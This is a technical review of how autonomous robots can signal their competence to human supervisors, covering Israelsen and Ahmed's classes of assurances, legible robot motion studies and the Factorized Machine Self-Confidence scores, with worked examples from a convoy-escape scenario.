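Israelsen and Ahmed sort designed soft assurances by how much worse the robot would do its job without them. Seeing the convoy vehicle steer round obstacles reassures its supervisor, and this assurance is *integral* because the vehicle would crash without collision avoidance. The speedometer on her screen is *supplemental* because removing it wouldn't change how the vehicle drives. Their seven classes, from most to least integral, are value alignment, interpretable models, human-like behaviour, user interaction, self-assessment, information visualization, and assessment left to the user.

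The scale is useful in practice because engineers have to plan an integral assurance from the start but can add a display years later. The order of the classes is only rough, and Israelsen and Ahmed let each class cover a wide range of the scale. For example, imitation eyes on a drone count as human-like behaviour, the third most integral class, but the drone flies just as well without them. A robot that relies on its supervisor's sightings belongs to the fourth class, yet it may fail without her.

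### Value alignment

A planner uses a utility function to rate each action in each situation, then picks the actions that score highest. Israelsen and Ahmed call a robot's values aligned when its utility function is approximately the same as the user's. The supervisor never sees either function, but when they are aligned, the vehicle tends to do what she would have done, so she finds it predictable and competent.

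Engineers can rarely write down what a user wants, so many methods have the robot learn it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function that a designer wrote as noisy evidence of what the designer meant. A robot can then remain uncertain about situations the designer never considered. Other methods make the learning cautious. Kahn and colleagues had a vehicle estimate its probability of collision and the uncertainty in that estimate, and penalized it more heavily for risking a collision at speed. The vehicle therefore visibly slows down when the risk is high.

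In the survey's road-network example, the supervisor has worked with older vehicles that sometimes took risks. The new vehicle learned its policy by a method that avoids dangerous experiments. She watches it handle the bad junctions more carefully than the older ones did and concludes that it is more competent.

This kind of assurance misleads when different values produce the same behaviour in the cases the supervisor sees. In the earlier two-road example, the vehicle deducted one point per minute and took the long road, as it would have with any deduction below 3.75 points. A supervisor who would deduct 3 points per minute sees it choose as she would, and cannot tell that it deducts only 1. Suppose that on the next network a 2-minute road gets the vehicle out 88% of the time and a 10-minute road 95%. The vehicle scores them at 74 and 80 and takes the long road. With her deduction, the scores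 are 70 and 60, so she wants the short one.

### Interpretable models

Engineers can also let the supervisor inspect the model that chooses the vehicle's actions, if the model is simple enough to read. In the survey's example, the vehicle uses a decision tree, a series of questions about the situation that ends in an action. When the vehicle makes an unexpected turn, the supervisor traces the conditions that led to it and finds that the vehicle was poorly equipped for the turn she thought was better. She learns something about the vehicle's limits that will also apply on later missions.

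Israelsen and Ahmed distinguish interpretable models, which the robot actually uses, from explanations, which may simplify a complicated model afterwards and need not match how it works. They report that interpretable models do not always perform worse than opaque ones. The bigger drawback is the design work, because engineers often build such models for one task and cannot easily reuse them.

Huysmans and colleagues ran experiments comparing several formats, including decision trees, decision tables and lists of rules. People tended to find trees and tables easiest, but the best format depended on the question. Explaining why the vehicle turned left at a particular point requires only a local understanding of the model, while judging whether it generally avoids bridges requires a global one.

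A decision tree with 12 yes-or-no questions before each decision has 4,096 possible end points. The supervisor can check any single turn by reading 12 answers, but she will never read the whole tree. After successfully tracing a few surprising turns, she may feel that she understands the vehicle, though she has seen perhaps one path in a thousand. Interpretable models mislead people who mistake understanding a few decisions for understanding the whole model, or who lack the expertise to read the model at all.

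### Human-like behaviour

People constantly judge each other's intentions and competence from how they move and behave, and designers can make robots that people judge in the same way. Tripp and colleagues found that the more human-like a technology was, the more closely people's reported trust in it resembled their trust in other people. But people do not always trust a more human-like technology more. Wu and colleagues had participants risk coins in a game against either an openly artificial opponent or an AI presented as a human, with human quirks such as uneven pauses. The participants trusted the openly artificial opponent more, perhaps because it seemed more consistent.

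Researchers have studied movement most closely. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what a person who knows the goal would expect, and legible if a person who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. For example, when a robot arm reaches efficiently for one of two cups, a person beside it may be unable to tell which cup it is reaching for until the arm is nearly there, because the motion looks much the same for both.

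Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *Generating Legible Motion*, turned legibility into something a planner can maximize. They assume that observers expect efficient movement, and so favour whichever goal the movement so far has served best. If the arm started at $S$ and has reached $Q$, the observer's probability for a goal $G$ is

$$P(G\mid \text{path so far})\propto \exp\big(V_G(S)-V_G(Q)\big)\,P(G),$$

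where $V_G(x)$ is the cost of the cheapest path from $x$ to $G$, and $P(G)$ is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole path, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{Legibility}=\frac{\int P(G_{\text{true}}\mid \text{path up to }t)\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}.$$

Here $f(t)$ is the weight, which can be the time remaining. The planner starts from the most predictable path and bends it step by step to raise the score.

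Suppose the cups stand 60 cm apart, each 50 cm from the gripper, and let cost be distance in units of 10 cm (the paper uses squared velocity). After moving 10 cm straight towards the right-hand cup, the gripper is 40 cm from that cup and 48 cm from the other. The formula gives the right-hand cup a probability of 69%. If the gripper instead first moves 10 cm sideways to the right, the probability is 77%. This makes the whole reach about 9% longer, but the person knows sooner which cup is left for her.

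If the gripper travels a metre to the right, past a cup that is only 30 cm to the right of where it started, the formula predicts that the observer will be 99.6% sure it is reaching for that cup. A real observer would suspect a fault. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore cap the cost of the path at $\beta$, which limits how much the planner can exaggerate the motion. They call the permitted range a "trust region", a term from optimization that has nothing to do with the observer's trust.

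They tested seven limits online. Each participant watched one slow video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped it when they felt confident of the answer. Earlier correct answers scored higher. In the 297 usable responses, moderate exaggeration helped, and the average score was highest at $\beta=40$. Above that, scores levelled off but did not fall significantly, which the researchers had not expected. At the highest limit, people either guessed almost immediately or waited until the end.

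A follow-up with 90 people examined a problem that the averages had hidden. Participants saw the first half of a path and then named the goal. They were more confident at $\beta=40$ than at $\beta=320$, where they more often believed that the robot was heading for neither goal. (The paper gives the p-value for confidence as 0.45, but this is presumably a misprint, because the test statistic implies a value well below 0.05.) Exaggeration misleads people once they can no longer interpret the path as a way of reaching one of the goals.

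*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) used a shared workspace instead of a moving dot. Eighteen people made up tea orders with a real two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant worked out which one it was reaching for and gathered matching ingredients. Each person worked with three kinds of motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which avoided collisions but might take an odd route to the cup. The main test was an order with the cups placed close together.

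Legible motion cut the time people took to identify the cup by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. The two kinds of motion did not differ when the cups were far apart. Total task time did not fall significantly, because some people who had guessed correctly kept looking back at the robot to check. But 15 of the 18 finished sooner with legible motion, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, so legible motion probably saved a little time overall. Functional motion did much worse than either, but the researchers had generated several functional paths and picked the least legible, which exaggerates the gap.

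Most participants preferred the legible motion, but they did not rate the robot as significantly more trustworthy than when it moved predictably. People acted sooner without reporting more trust, which fits poorly with a definition in which assurances work only through trust. But with 18 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase in trust.

Functional motion can mislead people in another way. The robot's odd routes came from a randomized search, but participants described it as looking around before choosing, or as having an agenda. One said that it had tricked them, and a couple rated this version the most intelligent of the three. People attribute purposes to robot movement whether or not it has any, and designers cannot stop them from doing so when a movement isn't meant to communicate anything.

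Later work tests legible motion in harder settings. *Through the Clutter* (2024) notes that earlier evaluations used abstract graphics or videos of tidy scenes, and tests legible planners on a real robot with people present and both cluttered and uncluttered tables. Clutter should matter in theory, because Dragan and Srinivasa showed that the most legible path to the middle of several goals is the direct one, since exaggerating in either direction suggests a neighbouring goal. They also found that legible paths can pass closer to obstacles than people expect. A planner might therefore exaggerate only when it helps. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a motion generator with adjustable legibility, so far tested only on simulated reaching.

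*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to an arm that a person steers while the robot infers which object she wants and helps her reach it. Legible movement can show her which object the robot has chosen, so that she can correct it. The researchers compared legible and standard assistance with 15 people, using a real arm and two objects placed close together. In simulated trials, they had paused halfway to ask what participants understood. Pausing the real arm would have disrupted the interaction and raised safety risks, so they instead asked how intuitive the robot was and how well the collaboration went. These ratings are useful, but a person can find a robot intuitive and still be wrong about which object it will pick.

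Drones can gesture with their flight paths. Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2014) borrowed principles from character animation to design flight motions for small drones that work near people. According to Israelsen and Ahmed, participants found these motions more natural and felt safer around them. In *Investigation of Communicative Flight Paths for small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 64 online participants labeled flight gestures and correctly recognized the one for landing, among others.

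A drone can also signal its direction with lights. In *Communicating Directionality in Flying Robots*, Szafir, Mutlu and Fong (2015) tested several signal designs on two commercial drones by asking people to predict where the drone would go. Three of the designs made people faster and more accurate than no signal, though there were trade-offs between how precise the signals were, how widely they applied and how usable people thought the drone was. One design resembled turn signals, and another resembled a pair of eyes that shifted with the drone's heading. The eyes show where the drone is going, not what it has detected, so a bystander who thinks it has looked at her might reasonably but mistakenly take that as a sign that it will avoid her.

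Kwon and colleagues (2018) designed movements that show what a robot is trying to do and why it cannot. Israelsen and Ahmed imagine the convoy vehicle doing this at a junction. The supervisor expects it to take road A, but it starts towards A, stops, and takes road B. She infers that some limitation kept it off A. The example works because she guesses correctly, but she could equally conclude that the planner had changed the route or that the steering was faulty, and each interpretation calls for a different response.

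The convoy also shows a limit of communicating through movement, since anyone who can see the vehicle, including the pursuer, can read its movements. A route that makes the destination obvious early would reassure the supervisor but also help the pursuer intercept the vehicle, so the vehicle should tell her its destination over a private channel.

### User interaction

Some robots use the supervisor as an extra sensor or planner, and she learns the robot's strengths by working with it. Sweet and Ahmed built a search task in which a robot looks for moving targets indoors while a human partner watches security cameras. She can report in ordinary phrases such as "nothing in the street", and the robot combines her reports with its own sensor data. It keeps searching on its own when she says nothing. Kaupp and Makarenko had a navigating robot ask for help only when it estimated that the answer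 would be useful enough to justify asking. They set the threshold after trials with people.

In the road network, the supervisor hears from another source that the pursuer is near the bridge and tells the vehicle, which then replans. Israelsen and Ahmed expect her trust to grow as she sees the vehicle use what she knows.

Her report helps only if it adds evidence. Suppose she based it on a road-sensor alarm on her screen, which the vehicle has already taken into account. The vehicle started with equal probabilities for the pursuer being at the bridge or the tunnel, and the alarm is four times as likely if the pursuer is at the bridge, so the vehicle already gives the bridge a probability of 80%. If it treats her report as a second, equally strong piece of evidence, that probability rises to 94%. She and the vehicle both become more confident without any new evidence.

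A robot's silence can mislead too. Tellex and colleagues designed an assembly robot that detects when something has gone wrong and asks a person for help. Israelsen and Ahmed think this lets people trust that problems will not go unreported, but the robot can report only the failures it detects. Suppose a robot fails on 10% of tasks. If it detects 80% of its failures, it has failed on about 2% of the tasks where it stays silent. If it detects only 30%, the figure is about 7%, and the supervisor cannot tell from the silence which kind of robot it is.

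### Self-assessment

A robot can estimate and report the limits of its own competence. Engineers can usually add this without changing how the robot does its job, so Israelsen and Ahmed place it towards the supplemental end. In their example, the vehicle compares a road network it has never seen with earlier ones to predict how good its planner's solution will be. It reports high confidence before setting off, and the supervisor lets it go. She may be reassured about the wrong thing, because a good solution to the planning problem does not help if the vehicle's map is out of date.

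Israelsen and Ahmed also put explanations in this class. Citing work by Lacave and Díez on probabilistic models, they distinguish explanations of the evidence, the model and the reasoning. The convoy vehicle could report to its supervisor that sensor 4 has fired, state its assumption that the pursuer moves at most one junction per minute, or explain how the alarm and that assumption led it to avoid the northern exit. She needs to hear about the evidence if she doubts the sensor, and about the assumption if she knows that the pursuer has a motorcycle.

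A robot can also explain its objectives with examples. Huang and colleagues had a robot choose examples of its own behaviour that would help a person infer them. Such examples could correct the misunderstanding about how much the vehicle values time. From watching the vehicle on the first network, the supervisor learns only that it values a minute at less than 3.75 points. If the vehicle shows her its choice on the second network, she learns that the value is below 1.75 points, so it values time less than she does.

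Explanations mislead when they are plausible but incomplete. Suppose the vehicle reports that it turned back because sensor 4 fired, when it would have turned back anyway because the road ahead had no side exits. The supervisor knows that sensor 4 often gives false alarms, so she overrides the turn and sends the convoy into a trap. An explanation can also increase unwarranted reliance on a machine, as happened when Dzindolet and colleagues told participants why their camouflage-detection aid might err.

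### Information visualization

Visualizations present the results of the robot's work, or its predictions, in a form the supervisor can take in quickly. Chadalavada and colleagues had a robot project its planned path onto the floor. Hutchins and colleagues proposed a panel of indicators that traces how uncertainty in each sensor and the planner affects the quality of their output, and then the mission. With this panel, the convoy's supervisor could see that tonight's rain has degraded a camera but hardly affects the chance of escape. Israelsen and Ahmed note that untrained operators would struggle to work out such effects themselves.

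Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory developed an influential framework for such displays, the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model. It sorts what a display can show into three levels. The first is what the robot is doing and intends to do, the second is why, and the third is what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. A convoy display at the first level would show the planned route. The second level would add the pursuer's suspected position, which led the robot to choose that route, and the third would add an estimated chance of escape.

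A display misleads when it looks more certain than the knowledge behind it justifies. Hutchins and colleagues' panel relies on experts' knowledge of how sensor errors affect the mission. In conditions the experts did not consider, the indicators still light up, with no visible warning to the supervisor. Similarly, a projected path shows the robot's planned route, but someone standing just outside the line may take it as a guarantee that the robot will stay on it.

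### Assessment left to the user

The least integral assurances are raw readings and plain performance, which the supervisor has to interpret herself. In the survey's example, she sees a high speedometer reading while the map shows that the vehicle is not moving. She infers from her training that the wheels are probably spinning or that the vehicle is stuck with its underside on the ground, so she sends help.

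This takes little effort, and engineers can add it as an afterthought. Israelsen and Ahmed list the assumptions engineers must then make: that users can form a good enough picture of how the robot works, that different users will draw similar conclusions, that nothing more compelling distracts them, and that common biases, such as giving too much weight to recent events, do no lasting harm. These assumptions are reasonable for a trained crew but poor for a consumer product. An untrained supervisor might read the same speedometer and wrongly conclude that the vehicle is making good progress.

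Experience with other automation can affect these judgements. In an experiment by Riley, people chose whether to let an automated aid of varying reliability classify characters while they did a second task. Airline pilots tended to use the aid more than students did, but the two groups reacted similarly when its reliability changed. The pilots were inclined to use automation before they had evidence that this aid was reliable.

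### Other ways to classify assurances

Israelsen and Ahmed also classify assurances by the robot capability they concern and the aspect of trust they should affect. They concentrate on three aspects of trust, namely competence, predictability and situational normality. They classify legible motion as a "motion-predictability" assurance, and suggest that work by Wang, Pynadath and Hill on automatically generated robot explanations covers both "perception-competence" and "planning-predictability". The convoy vehicle could offer assurances for several such pairs.

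| Capability | Aspect of trust | Example from the road network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception | Competence | "I detect this kind of vehicle 9 times out of 10" |
| Perception | Situational normality | "The sensors are reporting far more alarms than usual" |
| Planning | Competence | "I expect to escape on 8 missions out of 10 like this one" |
| Planning | Predictability | "If sensor 4 fires again, I will turn back" |
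| Motion | Predictability | Slowing and moving to one side well before a turn |

The pairing helps a designer notice gaps. For example, a supervisor may know exactly what the vehicle will do next but not whether it will work. The categories overlap in practice, as Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge, because a vehicle that behaves predictably also tends to look competent.

A component assurance describes one capability, while a composite assurance combines several components into one signal, such as an overall confidence score. Composites are easier to read but hide which component is low. If the vehicle averages a sensor score and a planner score, it displays 0.7 when the sensors are at 0.9 and the planner is at 0.5, and also when these are reversed. In the first case the supervisor should check the route, and in the second she should question the estimate of the pursuer's position. Israelsen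 and Ahmed leave open how best to combine components, and whether a composite has the same effect as its components together.

A telling assurance is the same for every user, while a tutoring assurance changes with the user's experience and other characteristics. A tutoring vehicle might explain every detour to a new supervisor and, after twenty missions, explain only the unusual ones. In 2019, Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no research on tutoring people in how much to trust a robot. Tutoring does not require measuring trust, since the vehicle in this example only has to count missions. It complicates handovers, because a supervisor taking over from a colleague may not realize that the colleague's display had stopped explaining routine detours.

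### Are built-in assurances more reliable?

Israelsen and Ahmed claim that supplemental assurances are typically weaker than integral ones. Designers build integral assurances to guarantee certain effects on trust and behaviour as far as possible, whereas supplemental ones only encourage appropriate behaviour and depend more on how people respond. They warn designers not to expect the same effects from both. They cite no experiment for this, and later list as an open question whether anyone can show that particular assurances cause particular behaviours.

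This is plausible because a supervisor can ignore a dial, but if she watches the vehicle at all she will see how it drives. Fraune and Knepper's *But Where Are You Going?!* combines findings from five studies at a large warehouse, including a focus group, an observation and an experiment. Workers near mobile robots cared most about how the robots moved, including how consistently. This supports the idea that movement gets people's attention, but people can still draw the wrong conclusions from it, as did the participants who saw cunning in a randomized arm movement.

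The motion experiments do not settle the question. Dragan and colleagues compared three kinds of motion, and left for future work when a robot should express its intent through motion and when through speech or gesture. Szafir and colleagues compared added signals with no signal. Legible motion is also hard to place on the scale from supplemental to integral. The arm can fetch the cup without it, so it looks supplemental if the arm's function is to fetch cups. But without it the person takes longer to start her part, so it looks more integral if the arm's function is to work with a person.

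Other researchers have studied movement and added signals together. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) considers how a robot should plan both its movement and its communication around people. Its "implicit communication" is movement that informs or affects people, which counts as an explicit assurance in the survey's terms if a designer plans it to influence trust. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) compares ways for robots to show their intended motion in spaces they share with people. Comparisons like these come closest to a direct test, but knowing where a robot will go is only part of deciding whether to delegate a task to it. None of the experiments described here compares a built-in assurance with an added one on the same robot and counts how often supervisors rely on the robot when they should.

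The claim also mixes two effects that such an experiment would have to separate. In the earlier example, the drone struggles in wind and its supervisor always relies on it, so the team succeeds 70% of the time. Suppose engineers improve the controller, raising the drone's success rate in wind from 50% to 60%. The team now succeeds 75% of the time, but the gain came from the controller and not from any change in the supervisor's behaviour. She still relies on the drone in wind, when she should fly by hand, which works 65% of the time.

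If the engineers had instead kept the old controller and added a wind warning, supervisors who acted on it would reach 77.5%, and those who ignored it would stay at 70%. The warning would outperform the better controller only if more than two thirds of supervisors acted on it. In this example, the built-in change is more dependable, but only the added warning can make reliance more appropriate.

A fair experiment would give four groups of supervisors either the old or the new controller, with or without the warning, and count how often each group relied on the drone when it should have. It would have to include some conditions in which flying by hand is better.

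## How a robot computes a report of its own competence

The "80% chance of escape" on the supervisor's screen comes from machine self-confidence, a robot's computed estimate of its own ability to carry out a given task to a given standard. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, require the estimate to allow for uncertainty about the world, the robot's own state, and its own reasoning and ability to act. An ordinary forecast would usually leave out uncertainty about the robot's reasoning. For example, the convoy vehicle might correctly predict how often its planned route will fail and still miss a much better route because its planner stopped searching too early.

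Hutchins and colleagues coined the term in 2015 for their panel of uncertainty indicators, whose values experts set by hand for each situation. Researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder wanted the robot to calculate the values itself from information it already produces while planning. Israelsen and Ahmed (2022), in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, compare this aim to a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an object from noisy measurements. The filter estimates the object's position and how large the error in that estimate is likely to be, and engineers can check the error estimate against the real errors.

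### The five factors

The Colorado method, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), splits the estimate into factors. Aitken and colleagues proposed five factors in 2016, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of them.

| Factor | What it asks | Example from the road network | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome assessment | Will this plan give acceptable results? | Falls if the vehicle must first make a long detour to collect something | Formulas and experiments |
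| Solver quality | Is the planning algorithm good enough for this task? | Rises if the planner simulates more possible futures | Formula and experiments |
| Model quality | Does the robot's model match the real world? | Rises if the model divides space and time more finely | Candidate statistical tests |
| Alignment quality | Has the robot correctly translated what the user wants? | Falls if the vehicle has to guess priorities from a vague instruction | Ideas for part of it |
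| Past experience | What do earlier missions suggest? | Falls if the vehicle did badly on this network before | Mostly a concept |

Only outcome assessment and solver quality have working formulas. The other three concern how people turned a real task into a mathematical model, which is harder to measure. For model quality, engineers can test whether logs of past missions resemble what the model would produce. The convoy vehicle has no such logs before its first mission on a new network, so it cannot run the test then.

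Israelsen and colleagues divide alignment into correctness, which is whether the robot's rewards rank outcomes as the user would, and coverage, which is whether the model contains everything the user cares about. If the convoy vehicle's model leaves out fuel, no choice of rewards will make the vehicle save it. The researchers know of no way to measure coverage. Past experience could include other robots' missions. If pursuers start waiting at choke points instead of giving chase, another vehicle's logs may show the change before anyone updates the model.

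The two formulas take the other three factors for granted. Israelsen and Ahmed acknowledge that the work to date assumes the robot has understood the user's intent perfectly and that its model describes the task perfectly. A high score therefore means the robot should do well *if* its model and goals are right.

The factors also affect each other. A finer map of the road network improves model quality, but it gives the planner more possibilities to search. Solver quality may then fall unless the planner gets more computing time.

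### Outcome assessment

The vehicle's planner already calculates the total reward it can expect from a plan, but Israelsen and colleagues give several reasons for computing another score. An expected reward of 80 would mean very little to a supervisor, because it is an average and doesn't show how widely the results vary or how bad the worst ones are. The size of a reward is also partly arbitrary, since engineers adjust rewards until the robot behaves well, and doubling all of them would change no decision.

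The original version of outcome assessment instead compares the possible results with a minimum that the user will accept, written $z^*$. The robot simulates its plan many times and records the total reward $z$ from each run. Let $P(z)$ be the proportion of runs that end with $z$. The average amount by which results exceed the minimum is $U$, and the average amount by which they fall short is $L$:

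$$U=\sum_{z>z^*}(z-z^*)\,P(z),\qquad L=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)\,P(z),\qquad \text{score}=\frac{U-L}{U+L}.$$

The score is 1 if every run exceeds the minimum, −1 if every run falls short, and 0 if the excess and the shortfall are equal.

In the earlier two-road example, with the penalty at one point per minute, the long road leaves the vehicle with 90 points 95% of the time and −110 otherwise. With a minimum of 0, $U$ is 85.5 and $L$ is 5.5, so the score is 80/91, or 0.88. The short road scores 0.59. The numerator, $U-L$, is the average reward minus the minimum, and the denominator is the average distance from the minimum in either direction. The sign of the score therefore depends only on whether the average result is acceptable, and its size depends on how consistent the results are.

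The ratio of $U$ to $L$ comes from finance, where analysts use it to compare investments against a target return. Israelsen and colleagues chose it partly because of prospect theory, Tversky and Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain prospects. In that theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, which is also how the score measures them. However, the score doesn't reflect people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, because it weighs both equally.

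The 2024 paper tests the score on a version of the convoy problem in which a doughnut truck must avoid a motorcycle gang. The truck gains 1,000 points for arriving, loses 1,000 if caught and loses 100 for each step on the road, so meeting a minimum of 0 requires arriving uncaught within about ten steps. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations on each of three maps. The score was −1 where the gang could always intercept the truck, higher but still low where few routes led to the destination, and much higher where there were several. The truck followed the best possible plan on each map, so the low scores were due to the difficulty of the maps, not poor planning.

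Ten steps is easy to understand, but the user can only express it as a minimum number of reward points, so she has to know how the engineers chose the rewards. The total also combines outcomes she may want to judge separately. A truck that skilfully evades the gang for half an hour keeps losing points for being on the road, so the score mostly measures whether it arrives quickly.

### Scoring outcomes instead of rewards

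Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version that avoids reward points, called generalized outcome assessment. They tried it on a simulated aircraft. According to Draper, the engineering company that worked with the Colorado researchers, the aircraft had to collect data from a radio tower while avoiding detection. The calculation has five steps:

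1. Simulate the mission many times and record something the user cares about, such as the number of targets visited.
2. Sort the results into classes and rank them from worst to best, so that a higher $z$ is always better.
3. Ask the user for the lowest rank she will accept, $z^*$.
4. Weigh the results at or above $z^*$ against those below it.
5. Turn the score into words.

For the fourth step, the formulas are

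$$U=\sum_{z\ge z^*}(z-z^*+1)\,P(z),\qquad L=\sum_{z<z^*}(z^*-z)\,P(z),\qquad \text{score}=\frac{U-L}{U+L}.$$

The added 1 makes a result exactly at the minimum count as a success. Without it, an aircraft that always visited exactly the three targets its supervisor asked for would have a $U$ of zero. (The papers write the score as $2/(1+(U/L)^{-1})-1$, which simplifies to the fraction above.)

Suppose the supervisor wants at least 3 targets, and an aircraft's simulations give it probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of visiting 1, 2, 3 and 4 targets. Then

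$$U=1(0.3)+2(0.4)=1.1,\qquad L=2(0.1)+1(0.2)=0.4,$$

and the score is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47. A second aircraft visits no targets with probability 0.3 and 3 targets with probability 0.7. Now $U$ is 0.7 and $L$ is 3(0.3) = 0.9, so the score is −0.2/1.6, or about −0.13.

Both aircraft meet the supervisor's minimum 70% of the time. Their scores differ because $U-L$ equals the chance of meeting the minimum plus the average result minus the minimum. The first aircraft averages 3 targets, and the second averages 2.1 because it gets none when it fails.

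The first aircraft's report would be "good", the label for scores from 0.2 to 0.5. Higher scores are "very good", and scores of −0.5 or lower are "very bad". The second aircraft's score of −0.13 could be either "bad" or "fair" because the published cut-offs overlap. In their 2025 study of an autonomous aircraft, Conlon and colleagues list "bad" as extending up to −0.1, but a later example has "fair" starting at −0.2.

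### Will supervisors read the score as a probability?

Israelsen and colleagues state that machine self-confidence is generally not the same as the likelihood of success. A plan may be very likely to succeed but only by a narrow margin, and a designer might reasonably have little confidence in it. The formula accounts for such margins, but a supervisor is likely to read the report as a prediction of whether the mission will succeed.

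The researchers' wording encourages readers to treat the score as a probability of success. The 2025 study explains "fair" as an even chance of success or failure, and "very good" as high certainty of success. But on a mission with six targets and a minimum of three, a score of exactly 0 is consistent with anything from a 20% to a 75% chance of success. The chance is 20% if the aircraft visits either all six targets or two, and 75% if it visits either three or none. Even the 2024 paper has this problem. In one of its examples, a robot is equally likely to finish 25 points above the minimum or 5 below, which gives a score of 0.67. The paper describes this robot as "fairly likely" to exceed the minimum, though it fails half the time. Its report would be "very good" under the published labels.

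This distinction sometimes changes the supervisor's decision. In the first section's drone example, she flew by hand with a 65% success rate. If she needs three targets and two are no use to her, she should prefer either of these aircraft to flying by hand, because both succeed 70% of the time. A report of "bad" would probably discourage her from using the second one. If two targets are nearly as useful as three, the second aircraft's lower score is reasonable, because the first aircraft's failures matter much less to her.

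The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Sorting the second aircraft's same results into just two classes, "fewer than 3" and "3 or more", raises its score from −0.13 to 0.4 and changes its label to "good". With two classes, the score is always twice the probability of success minus 1, so a reader who knows the rule can calculate the probability from the score. Some later work by Acharya and colleagues uses an equivalent version, which counts only how often the robot meets the minimum. The two-class version seems better when the supervisor cares only about whether the robot meets that minimum.

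Robots can also report the frequency directly. In the user study *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026), participants read that a robot estimates it can put a drink can in a basket "3/5 times, or 60%", that it may fail by missing the basket, and that it succeeded 7 times out of 10 on a similar task. They then rate, among other things, how surprised they would be if it failed. In the same style, the second aircraft could report that it visited three targets on 7 of 10 simulated flights and none on the other 3. The supervisor would then know both how often it fails and how badly, and could decide how much a total failure matters. This report takes longer to read than one word, which is a real drawback if she is watching several aircraft.

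### Solver quality

A vehicle may not carry enough computing power to find the best plan for a large road network, in which case it has to use an approximate plan. Solver quality estimates how good the vehicle's planner is for the task. Israelsen and colleagues compare it to an athlete's ability, not the athlete's chance of winning a particular match. A very able player may be too far behind to win, and a poor player may not know enough to judge the situation.

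The 2024 paper shows why a supervisor needs both scores. On the easiest of the three doughnut-truck maps, the researchers had the truck follow a plan from a planner that had not finished computing. Every simulated run ended below the minimum, so outcome assessment gave −1. That was correct for that plan, but the outcome score alone would have suggested that no plan could succeed on that map. In this case, the supervisor should give the planner more time instead of cancelling the delivery.

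Israelsen and colleagues measure a planner's quality by comparing it with a "trusted solver", a planner that is good but too slow or demanding to run on the vehicle. The best possible plan would be the ideal comparison, but a vehicle that had that plan would use it. Engineers run the trusted solver in advance on a set of training networks and simulate each plan to see what rewards it earns. They then train a surrogate model to predict the trusted solver's rewards on a new network from features such as the number of junctions and how reliably the vehicle makes its planned moves. The idea comes from research on predicting how long an algorithm will take on a problem without running it.

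On a mission, the vehicle plans with its own solver, simulates that plan, and compares the rewards with those that the surrogate predicts for the trusted solver. Let $\mu_C$ and $\sigma_C$ be the mean and standard deviation of its own simulated rewards, and $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ the predicted values for the trusted solver. The comparison uses the Hellinger distance $H$, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. For bell-shaped distributions,

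$$H^2=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_C\sigma_T}{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\mu_C-\mu_T)^2}{4(\sigma_C^2+\sigma_T^2)}\right).$$

This distance can exaggerate small differences. If one planner always earns almost exactly 1 point and another almost exactly 2, their distributions don't overlap, but the difference is trivial when rewards on other networks run from −1,000 to 1,000. The formula therefore scales $H$ by the difference in means relative to $r_H-r_L$, the range of rewards in the training data:

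$$q=\pm\sqrt{\frac{|\mu_C-\mu_T|}{r_H-r_L}}\;H,\qquad \text{solver quality}=\frac{2}{1+e^{-5q}}.$$

The sign is positive if the vehicle's own planner has the higher mean. (Both papers print $-q/5$ in the exponent, but their worked values fit only $-5q$. The 2024 paper also reverses the sign of the difference in means.)

Solver quality runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that the two planners are equally good. Suppose the trusted solver is expected to average 800 points with a standard deviation of 300, the vehicle's planner averages 500 with a standard deviation of 400, and the training rewards span 2,000 points. Then $H$ is about 0.32, $q$ is about −0.13 and the solver quality is about 0.70. The planner earns 62.5% of the trusted solver's average reward, so the 0.70 shouldn't be read as a percentage of the trusted solver's performance. The score would also change if the training set had a wider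 range of rewards.

Israelsen and colleagues tested the measure on planners that look different numbers of moves ahead. On a network with 13 junctions, the trusted solver looked 9 moves ahead. Planners that looked only 1 or 2 moves ahead scored about 0.4, one that looked 4 ahead scored 0.92, and those that looked 6 or more ahead were about as good as the trusted solver. On a network with 45 junctions, where the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, a planner that looked 10 ahead scored only 0.43, so testing it only on the small network would have overstated its competence on the larger one.

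Looking further ahead did not always help, so a designer could not rank the planners by lookahead alone. On the large network, the planner that looked 1 move ahead scored 0.83, much better than those that looked 4 to 19 moves ahead. The researchers suggest that planners with moderate lookahead detected the danger but found no way past it, so they delayed and lost points for staying on the road.

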